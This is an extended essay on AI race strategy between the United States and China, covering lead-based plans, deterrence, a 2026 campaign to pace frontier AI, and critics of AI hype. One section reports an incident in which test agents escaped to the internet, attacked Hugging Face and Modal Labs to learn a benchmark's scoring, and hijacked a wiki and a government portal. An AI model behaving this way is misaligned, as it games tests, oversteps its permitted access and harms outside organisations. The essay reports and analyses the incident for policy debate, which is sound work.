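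Aschenbrenner's safety plan also depends on America's lead. During the rapid growth from AGI to superintelligence, America might need to stop for six months, or move much of its computing power from making AI stronger to making it safe. A two-year lead would leave time for this, but a two-month lead would not. Once America was clearly going to win, it would offer China a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting rules on safety and proliferation. Aschenbrenner calls an earlier treaty "fanciful", because a country that secretly broke it might gain a decisive advantage within months.

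The idea of a government project soon had some official support. In its 2024 report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as Rendall and colleagues recount.

### Amodei's entente and the case for chip controls

Amodei proposed a related plan in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. He defined "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and able to run as millions of copies, and he thought it could come as early as 2026. He wanted a coalition of democracies to be ahead when it came, even if only for a while. The coalition would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries.

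The coalition would use military superiority as the "stick" and a share in the benefits of AI as the "carrot" for countries that supported it, until even its worst adversaries were better off giving up the competition. Amodei called this an "entente strategy", a name taken from a forthcoming RAND paper. He hoped it might lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies keeping the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, likewise urged the United States to start working with its allies at once to secure a "democratic advantage" in frontier AI.

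In January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, Amodei argued that export controls on chips mattered even more than before. *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025) quotes his prediction that if China could get millions of chips, there would be a "bipolar world", in which China might pull ahead by devoting more talent and money to military uses. If China couldn't get them, he wrote, the world would be "unipolar", at least temporarily. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* quotes his suggestion that such a lead might become "a durable advantage", because AI can help make better AI.

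A week later, Schneider (2025), in *ChinaTalk*, asked Amodei how he had come to support export controls after warning about races. Amodei answered that a country can stay ahead by accelerating or by holding back its rival. Accelerating leaves less time to be careful, whereas export controls widen the gap without reducing that time. If the United States were two years ahead, he said, it might spend six months making its own systems safe. He admitted that the plan "may be futile".

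How America gains its lead over China affects how long it can wait before launching superintelligence. Suppose that at the present pace America would build it in four years, six months before China. It could spend those six months on safety and launch after four and a half years without falling behind. If racing brings the date forward to three years and doubles the lead to twelve months, America must launch after four years at the latest. If chip controls double the lead without any racing, it can wait five years. Racing may still be worthwhile if researchers can spend the extra months studying nearly finished systems. But by Amodei's own reasoning, chip controls are the better method, and his entente would combine them with rapid scaling.

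### How a rival might react

Max Tegmark replied to Amodei in *The Hopium Wars* that if the West pursues the entente, China will almost certainly race too, and both sides will cut corners on safety. He called this a "suicide race". An arms race leaves the winner better off than the loser, but he thought both sides would lose this one, because somebody would probably build AGI before anyone knew how to control it.

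Tegmark proposed instead that each country set its own safety standards for AI out of self-interest. Companies could sell AI they could control, but AGI would need quantitative safety guarantees. One commenter on the post suspected the real disagreement was about whether people should fear losing control of AI more than permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who mainly fears authoritarian rule might accept much of Tegmark's argument and still prefer to race.

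A rival that can't catch up might attack instead. Aschenbrenner expected the incentives for first strikes to be "tremendous" initially, because there would be only a limited time before somebody pulled irreversibly ahead. His argument about a closing window therefore applies to China too, but the country that is behind may do best to sabotage the leader before the window closes. Van Evera described declining states in the same position.

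Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built their plan around this problem in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Eric Schmidt had co-written the call for a "democratic advantage" in December 2024, and Alexandr Wang had told President Trump in January 2025 that America must win the "AI war". But in March they and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued that if one country sought a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps with cyberattacks on its training runs, and might bomb its data centres if nothing else worked.

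They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and want governments to rely on it as a deterrent. Countries could keep competing in AI, but none could safely try for dominance.

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, name three dangers of a race to superintelligence: the United States could lose, the race could start a war, and AI could escape human control. They are less sure than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that a rival would attack, because officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not stop a programme, and few governments would bomb a nuclear-armed country over work that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly.

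This uncertainty is a problem for both plans. If China would not attack, its threat of sabotage deters nobody, and if it would, America may never reach the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner wants. Deterrence also requires a line that both sides recognise. A bid for dominance could look like one more large training run, whereas a nuclear launch is hard to mistake for anything else.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman object more generally that the beliefs that justify racing to superintelligence also make the race self-defeating. If superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage, rivals have a strong reason to stop its development by force. A system able to defeat any army could also overpower its makers if they lost control of it, and a leader who did control it could use it against democracy at home. A weaker system would be less dangerous in all these ways,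 but there would be little reason to race for it because coming second would matter less. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries' main problem is trust, since each would rather hold back if it were confident that the other would too.

The argument is strongest against a government that wants lasting dominance. It is weaker against one that wants a modest lead to bargain with, because a modest lead would frighten rivals less. The danger of losing control also depends on how hard alignment is, as well as on how powerful the system is. If alignment turned out to be easy, even a system powerful enough to be decisive might obey its makers.

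### Measuring and keeping the lead

The two-year lead in Amodei's interview was hypothetical. In January 2025, he estimated that DeepSeek had come close to the performance of American models 7 to 10 months older, according to Kowatek's *Anthropic's CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*. If America spent six months of a lead that size on safety, it would have one to four months left.

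Lengthening the lead with chips would be expensive. Amodei told Schneider that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls roughly fourfold each year. If this were the only source of progress and both countries' computing power stayed constant, America would need 16 times as much computing power as China to stay two years ahead, but less than three times as much to stay nine months ahead. If automated researchers made costs fall sixteenfold a year in both countries, the 16-fold advantage would give America a lead of only one year. Aschenbrenner could answer that the leader would have those researchers first, so its advantage in capability would grow. This is plausible, provided that nobody steals the automated researchers.

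The American and Chinese governments would also struggle to measure the lead, so each could believe it was winning. AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and tests of what it can do are imprecise. This is a particular problem for Aschenbrenner, because he expects China to accept a deal once it knows that it has lost. Strict security at American laboratories would make theft harder, but it would also give China less evidence that it was behind.

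### Whether the leader would slow down for long enough

Opponents of American AI legislation say that China will jump ahead if the United States slows itself down. Amodei told Schneider that this argument was "absolutely correct". Under his plan, American officials would have to accept it for years and then decide, at the most dangerous moment, that it no longer applied. Aschenbrenner suggests two years as a healthy lead. But officials who can't tell whether their lead is two years or ten months will always have a reason to keep going.

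Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also expect this kind of pressure. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, they recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind a rival. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner took for granted that the US government would care about safety. In their view, the Trump administration has pursued dominance in AI and shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned.

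A leader could also use the time to become stronger. Aschenbrenner writes of the "terrible temptation" to use superintelligence to crush opposition, and hopes that Americans will instead rely on the wisdom of their constitution's framers, but he names nothing that would make them do so. Amodei's partial answer for private companies is that Congress can bind all of them with one law, but a law helps less if the government itself wants to go faster.

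Even a leader that did slow down might not have enough time. Both men use six months as their example, the same length as the pause proposed in the 2023 letter. Scher and colleagues doubt that even five years would be enough to solve alignment. Aschenbrenner is more optimistic and considers the problem solvable, though he warns that things could easily go wrong if AI improves very fast.

The success of these plans depends largely on how much of the safety research AI can do. If AI researchers worked ten times as fast as people, they could do five years' work in six months. But some experiments take a fixed time to run, and people would still have to check the results. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei himself argues that slow experiments, missing data and human institutions would limit what very intelligent systems could achieve in biology. Safety research probably has some of the same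 limits.

### Something to bargain with

The best reply to these objections is that a country without a lead has nothing to bargain with. If the two countries were level, Amodei told Schneider, America would have to fear both unsafe Chinese AI and Chinese domination. Neither country could then risk stopping, but a country with a lead could stop without losing the race. Few governments give up a race they expect to win, so an American lead would also give China a reason to negotiate.

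The critics' plans can also fail at several points. If each of the five conditions for the plan to race first had an independent 80% chance of holding, all five would hold only about a third of the time. A treaty that depended on five equally uncertain conditions, such as agreement, inspection and enforcement, would be no more likely to succeed. Critics therefore can't show that a treaty is more likely to work just by finding weak points in the plan to race first.

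Aschenbrenner also appeals to nuclear history, in which the United States led, offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear power, and got a non-proliferation regime in return. America's lead did help it bargain with countries that had no nuclear weapons, but this history doesn't support using a lead to reach a settlement with the main rival. The United States was the only country with the bomb when it proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb in 1949. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, the Soviet Union already had thousands of warheads, and Soviet diplomats had helped draft the treaty.

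A country can also bargain with things other than a lead in AI. For example, America could offer to relax its chip controls in return for inspections. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises Daniel Kokotajlo's "Plan A" of 2026, a verified deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until around 2040. The deal would let several companies in several countries reach similar levels of AI capability, so that no single project built an overwhelming lead. If it broke down, each country could use kill switches to destroy the computing power its rival had added since the deal began. That would partly address Aschenbrenner's worry about a secret dash, but each government would have to trust its rival with the power to destroy those computers.

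Rendall and colleagues suggest that the United States could share safety methods with China, since no country wants its rival to lose control of superintelligence. This is a smaller step that needs neither a lead nor a treaty. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But those devices already worked, and nobody yet has a comparable method for controlling superintelligence.

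Amodei told Schneider in an interview that he was sceptical about cooperation with China but thought America should try. He said a truly convincing demonstration that AI was an imminent danger to civilisation might change the situation, but nobody had produced one as of February 2025.

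## The 2026 campaign to pace frontier AI

Amodei said in 2025 that a truly convincing demonstration of danger might lead the United States and China to cooperate. In July 2026 OpenAI accidentally came closer to producing such a demonstration. It was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, with reduced refusals, on ExploitGym, which measures whether AI can exploit real software flaws. According to OpenAI's account in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the agents used a previously unknown flaw to reach a machine with internet access. They then concluded that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test.

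Over four days the agents targeted Hugging Face and a second company, Modal Labs, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*. METR, which investigated independently, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but no one had asked the agents to attack either company.

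### The employees' letter

A week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing automated AI development. An early copy has 1,171 names, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Unlike most signatories of the 2023 letter, who wanted other people to stop, these signatories wanted somebody to make it possible for all of them to slow down together.

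The campaigners asked for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a pause. They warned that AI companies "could be close to automating AI research" but gave no date. The closing window in their argument is the time left to develop the ability to slow down before it is needed. This makes the argument's third premise easy to defend, because preparing to slow down requires giving up much less than slowing down does.

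Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, examined whether the window is real. They cite an Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety, in which the company's models achieved a 97% improvement and two human researchers achieved 23% in a similar amount of time. They also cite a simple METR forecast that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. But they find it unclear how much this automation has sped up progress so far, and a shortage of computing power may hold it back. They conclude that the government should prepare now with measures it would not regret if the danger proved exaggerated.

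The signatories disagreed about what should follow. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter, as Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, so it was less of a staff revolt than it may have looked. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

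### Three windows in one essay

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with employee-level access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei also wanted companies to start setting standards voluntarily because "passing laws can take time" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

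His essay appeals to three opportunities that will not last. The first is the chance to cure people who are now ill. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He mentions his father's death and his own early-stage cancer, which doctors could not have treated fifty years earlier. These cases show how much the timing of a cure can matter, but they are not evidence of when AI will produce one. If he is right about the date, some people would die during a slowdown who could otherwise have been cured. On the earlier estimate that each year of delay would lead to the deaths of at most 0.76% of the people now alive, a two-year slowdown would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 1.5 percentage points to be worthwhile for them.

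The second window is the time left to prevent a takeover of the internet, which Amodei fears could happen within 6 to 12 months. He imagines a swarm as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable, which could use a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His evidence is the attack and the speed-up that changed his mind about slowing down.

Later disclosures support the part about misalignment. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also took over a German software wiki to use as a message board and got into a non-public Australian Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of such activity. But these incidents are weak evidence that agents could soon keep control of the whole internet when defenders also have AI. Amodei's period runs from March to September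 2027. If no botnet appears by the end of it, it may be hard to tell whether he was wrong or whether companies prevented it.

The third window is America's lead over China, which limits how long the United States can slow down. In a passage that Zilan Qian quotes, Amodei warns that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he wrote in November that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, Anthropic had already urged Washington to protect the lead. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reported the paper's forecast that Huawei would supply only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

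The first and third windows are reasons to hurry, and the second is a reason to slow down. Together they suggest some intermediate speed, but choosing it would require estimates of the benefits and harms of a month's delay. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk, but a lead of 6 to 12 months is too short for that. American companies could take the extra time only if the lead grew or China slowed down too, and Amodei wants to pursue both through chip controls and negotiations.

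### Washington and Beijing

Altman agreed with Amodei and said OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. He postponed OpenAI's share sale until 2027 to concentrate on safety, according to Business Today's *'Don't kill the Golden Goose'*. Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed support.

President Trump opposed a slowdown. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, and he called the companies' fears a hoax, as The Straits Times reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them. David Sacks, by then his former AI adviser, suspected regulatory capture, in which established companies use rules to keep out newer rivals. The two objections are hard to reconcile, because rules that bankrupted the leading companies would not protect their position.

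Sacks also told companies that if their unreleased models frightened them, they should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". That is a fair challenge to a company that already has a dangerous model, but it doesn't address the employees' fear that anyone who slowed down alone would lose to a competitor.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said AI companies should be accountable for what they create, but the United States had to stay ahead of China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would give up America's competitive edge. But the government accepted some of what Amodei wanted. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed in late September, is voluntary but encourages outside oversight. The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

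Asked about the slowdown, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering" and confrontation would hamper global governance of AI. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who thought the American advocates and opponents of a slowdown both wanted to contain China and preserve American dominance. One of them, Ma Jihua, predicted that "no company will actually slow down".

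The experts were right that both American camps want to stay ahead, since Amodei says so openly and asks for tighter chip controls. But someone who only wanted to contain China could ask for tighter controls without offering to slow his own company. The experts' theory also doesn't explain why employees asked for an international effort. A Chinese state newspaper has its own reason to portray American safety concerns as a pretext, because doing so makes the chip controls look less justified.

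### A wait of 60 to 90 days

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His law would require companies to assess the risks of frontier models, submit them to outside tests and accept embedded evaluators. It would also let regulators block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he proposed no values for these thresholds.

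The most specific proposal is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. For 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model, a company could use it for safety work but not to improve the capabilities of future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait would give people time to study each model before using it to help build the next one.

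A 90-day wait would delay progress by much less than 90 days, because researchers could keep using the previous model. If research goes one and a half times as fast with a new model as with the old one, 90 days of work with the old model would take 60 days with the new one, so researchers would lose 30 days. Over six generations of models, they would lose about six months.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a much more detailed model and estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide distributions. He generously assumed that the rule would apply to every small model improvement from January 2027.

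Anthropic adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. It also delayed the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next frontier model, from November to January, and held back the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Amodei said no security incident had caused the training delay, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Lifland estimated that the 14-day wait would postpone his two milestones by about two and four weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout rapid self-improvement. He estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research would continue, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

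Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wrote that the 14-day wait was so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He had compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and now thought Amodei was offering to slow to 85. Lifland's figures support him if the wait is mainly meant to delay dangerous AI. Two weeks is also short if the main aim is to study a model before relying on it, but the experiment could then show whether such a rule works in practice.

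Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video company Argil, objected that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could stop it. This is unfair, because Amodei asks for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. But Lifland, who supports giving officials this power, thinks officials will have to make disputed judgements because the science of assessing AI risk is so immature.

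Amodei treats urgency as a reason to leave states free to act, unlike the supporters of the 2025 bar on state AI laws. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his argument that "given the urgency of the situation" a federal law should mainly set a minimum. Mowshowitz agrees but doubts Amodei's broader strategy of keeping Anthropic at the frontier and setting an example for others. He thinks it encourages companies to race towards superintelligence with safety practices that remain far too weak.

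### Suspicion about the share sale

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* noted that some readers took the September essay for a marketing ploy before Anthropic's share sale. The company's shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before the second essay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders never saw the original training schedule and can't check when training starts. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security and alignment are good enough to end the delay. Before the second essay, it released new models on 22 September and 9 November.

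The same article gives evidence that Anthropic did not invent the delay for publicity. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, where a false statement could have had legal consequences. The prospectus also listed the possible loss of ground to competitors as a risk to investors. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the day the essay came out, but an index provider was adding them to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise is poor evidence that investors rewarded the announcement. The delay was probably real, but it also did the company little enough harm to be good publicity.

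### How long a slowdown the lead allows

Lifland's main disagreement with Amodei is about how long it will take to make the risk very small. He thinks it will take many years of slower development, far more than America's lead allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he thinks America should resume, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

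An analysis in ChinaTalk suggests that the American lead over China might last longer than most people assume. It estimates that Chinese models are about six or seven months behind American ones. The true gap may be two months longer, because American companies tend to hold back their best models for a while before releasing them. Some of China's progress comes from following American companies, by training on the outputs of their models (distillation) and by buying data and training environments that have become cheaper since American companies first used them.

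The Institute for Progress estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation shortens this lead by about six and a half months. A ChinaTalk writer therefore thinks China would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow American companies at all. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would also have fewer new advances to copy.

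The table subtracts three possible delays from the two estimates of the lead, using 6.5 months for the present lead and 13.5 months for the lead without following. It assumes that China's own efforts continue at the same rate. The first delay is Lifland's estimate for the 60 to 90 day wait, and the other two, one year and two years, come from Amodei's "extra year or two".

| Delay to American AI | If China gains as much from following as now | If China gains nothing from following |
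|---|---|---|
| 3.5 to 5 months | United States 1.5 to 3 months ahead | United States 8.5 to 10 months ahead |
| 1 year | China 5.5 months ahead | United States 1.5 months ahead |
| 2 years | China 17.5 months ahead | China 10.5 months ahead |

The result should lie between the two columns, and closer to the second for long delays, because a country that has caught up no longer has a leader to follow. The United States could probably wait as long as Amodei proposes without losing its lead. An extra year of delay would use up most or all of the lead, and two years would eliminate it unless China slowed down or America's advantage in chips grew. Amodei's warning about China is therefore only a weak objection to his own bill, though it is a strong reason against a much longer slowdown by the United States alone.

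Both columns depend on evidence that could change quickly. Anthropic believes new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Developers who use Claude for programming can still see its actions, even when Anthropic hides its reasoning. That matters because programming is the skill that contributes most directly to self-improvement.

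Parrack argues that measuring America's lead in months overlooks its main advantage: it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese competitor. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to computing power, so he estimates that the American company could do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. If the two countries drew level, American companies could rebuild a six-month lead in about seven months.

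The United States could also put more AI to work. If China spent half its computing power on research and the United States spent the same amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left to run AI (8.5 units to China's 0.5). Parrack adds that a slower pace might have little downside if it prevented setbacks such as OpenAI's forced pauses and cancelled release, and that it would give companies time to protect their models from theft.

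If Parrack is right, losing the lead for a few months would be reversible, which undermines the first premise of the argument for hurrying. But he assumes that slowing down is good for safety, and his case depends on chip controls continuing to work. A few months of parity could also be decisive if AI were improving itself very quickly by then. The compute advantage is most reassuring if the slowdown begins well before AI can do its own research.

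### Whether any lead would be enough

Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that better estimates will settle the matter. When she visited Washington, several people told her that the United States should get further ahead so that it would be more comfortable slowing down. She asked how far ahead was enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Amodei wants the lead to be "as large as possible".

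Qian thinks people keep changing the standard by citing other Chinese strengths. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but it lacks the advanced chips to use that power for AI. People also worry about Chinese researchers going home, yet of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. She concludes that anxiety about losing makes people overreact to such evidence, and that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against slowing down.

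Her conversations are only anecdotal evidence, and wanting a safety margin is not irrational when both sides can hide their best models. But anyone making a closing-window argument needs to be able to say when its condition would be met. Officials could test her claim by naming a lead, such as nine months on a published index, at which they would accept a slowdown. She would be right if they reached that lead and then asked for twelve months.

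### Four outcomes of a race

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to ask when two countries would each choose a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. Each country either races, with a 15% chance of disaster if it wins, or pauses, which makes it slower but completely safe. *C* is the harm from a disaster relative to the value of winning safely, so *C* = 2 means that a disaster would be twice as bad as a safe win would be good.

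Two countries can end up in one of four situations. In "Preemption", both race. In "Trust", each pauses if it expects the other to and races otherwise. In "Subversion", the leader pauses but the other races to overtake it. In "Safe Harmony", both pause.

The table applies their formulas to a case in which the winner takes everything and both countries are fairly certain how much capability superintelligence requires. It shows the values of *C* that produce each outcome, first when the countries would be equally likely to win and then when the leader would have a 90% chance of winning if both made the same choice.

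| Outcome | Equal chances | Leader has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption: both race | *C* below 1.6 | *C* below 1.0 |
| Trust: both pause or both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | does not occur |
| Subversion: only the leader pauses | does not occur | 1.0 to 3.7 |
| Safe Harmony: both pause | above 8.9 | above 3.7 |

A large lead makes it easier for the leader to pause. A leader with a 90% chance of winning still has about a 67% chance if it pauses while its rival races, and it avoids the risk of causing a disaster itself. This supports Amodei's view that a lead gives the United States room to slow down. But it also produces the outcome American officials fear, in which China races because the United States has paused. A pause by both countries is easier to achieve when the prize for winning is smaller.

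The model may make pausing look better than it is, because it assumes that a country that pauses can still build superintelligence and is then certain to control it. Lifland and Scher and colleagues doubt that even several years of work would provide that certainty. The game also has only one round, so neither country can start cautiously and respond to what the other does. The paper is a preprint that has not gone through peer review, and two of its authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

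The result also depends on how large leaders believe *C* is. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments see the cost of losing control as rising, citing the safety summits and institutes that followed the 2023 letter. Trump's description of the danger as a hoax implies a value near zero, which would put the United States in Preemption unless it already had an overwhelming lead. Roussel and colleagues' model also omits the option Amodei recommends, continuing more slowly with more effort on safety. They suggest adding it in future work but expect it to be rational only under very specific circumstances.

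## Critics who say both sides exaggerate AI

Pause campaigners and most people who want to beat China to AGI assume that AI will soon be extremely powerful. If they are wrong, governments have no superintelligence to halt or decisive lead to lose. Some critics go further and call the frightening predictions a form of advertising.

### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in his February 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*. The word means criticism that accepts and spreads sellers' exaggerated claims about a technology's power. One of his examples was *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary warning that social media companies could manipulate their users' behaviour. The companies made much the same claim to advertisers, and Vinsel thought critics should have checked whether it was true. The writer Cory Doctorow likewise mocks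 Mark Zuckerberg for selling investors a "mind-control ray", as Belshaw recounts in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*.

Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the word to predictions that AGI would destroy humanity. LeCun (2023), then Meta's chief AI scientist, called Vinsel's essay excellent. Meta owns some of the social networks that *The Social Dilemma* attacked, so he too had an interest in the argument he praised.

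### The hype charge against the pause letter

The pause letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The paper calls a language model a "stochastic parrot" because it strings words together by their statistical patterns, without reference to meaning. On 31 March 2023 the four answered the letter in a statement from DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded.

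They supported some of the letter's requests, such as watermarks, which they had proposed themselves. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these requests. In their view, language that makes software sound like a mind leads people to trust its output uncritically and to blame the machine for harm instead of the company that built it. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to take responsibility for their products' output.

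The four researchers also objected to the letter's claim that society must adapt to AI. They wrote that the AI race was not "a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run". That objection applies to accelerationists at least as much as to pause campaigners. They agreed that it was time to act, but because companies were already exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power, not because of a forecast about AI.

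They complained that the letter addressed none of the present harms, which was partly unfair because its signatories had asked for liability rules and worried about AI-generated propaganda. They also called powerful digital minds "imaginary" without discussing how fast the technology might improve. Mitchell made a narrower criticism to Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. She said the letter treated questionable ideas as given and promoted a narrative that benefited the Future of Life Institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute.

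Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna extended the case in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They argue that "doomers" and "boosters" both assume very powerful AI is inevitable and disagree only about whether it will ruin or rescue humanity. They consider "AI" a marketing term for several unrelated kinds of automation. They advise people to ridicule inflated claims and to ask what a product automates, who benefits and who gets hurt. Those are good questions to ask of a hospital or a welfare office that is buying software, but they are less useful for estimating danger, because a program that only produces text can still produce working code for a cyberattack.

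### Three different claims

Critics of hype often argue that transformative AI is not near, that warnings about its power help companies sell it, and that focusing on future dangers draws attention away from present harms. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

Of these critics' claims, only the claim that transformative AI is not near contradicts the idea that the time to act is running out. The evidence for or against this claim is technical and economic: how much work AI can finish without help, whether it speeds up research, and whether productivity rises. A prediction can come true whether or not companies benefit from it.

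The claim that warnings help companies sell would need evidence that customers or investors respond to them, or that companies issue them only when doing so doesn't hurt their business. Boasts clearly matter to investors. Elon Musk has said that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and Tech Policy Press editor Justin Hendrix argued in *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype* that trillions in investment require such hype and also cause it. The evidence about warnings is weaker. TechCentral.ie's *The great threat from artificial intelligence* suggests that Amodei's slowdown would suit established companies by keeping challengers away, but Anthropic also told investors that delays might make it lose ground to competitors.

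Another test is whether a company's requests match its warnings. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* points out that Amodei expected powerful AI within a year or two, yet wanted governments to begin with transparency rules and add binding ones later. California did not pass such a transparency law until September 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT appeared. Amodei may not have fully believed his own timeline, or he may have thought Congress would pass nothing stronger. He has since asked for a law that could block dangerous models.

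Displacement is the hardest of the three to show, because it requires knowing what people would otherwise have done. A hearing on extinction displaces one on exploited data workers only if the committee would otherwise have held the second. Researchers have run experiments on whether warnings of catastrophe make people care less about present harms. Vinsel blames the critics themselves. According to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he complained in 2024 that academics who denounce the harms of technology often choose to study whatever is newest and most hyped, even though hardly anybody uses it yet. Counting research papers and grants could show whether he is right.

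### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who distrust numerical estimates of extinction risk, have made the most detailed case that AI is not an exception among technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. They deny being AI sceptics. Some critics, including Watters (2026) in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, reject even the label "normal technology".

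Their argument depends on separating four things, as they explain in the version in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use. A method can improve within months in a laboratory, but diffusion can't happen as fast because it may require firms to reorganise and legislators to change the law.

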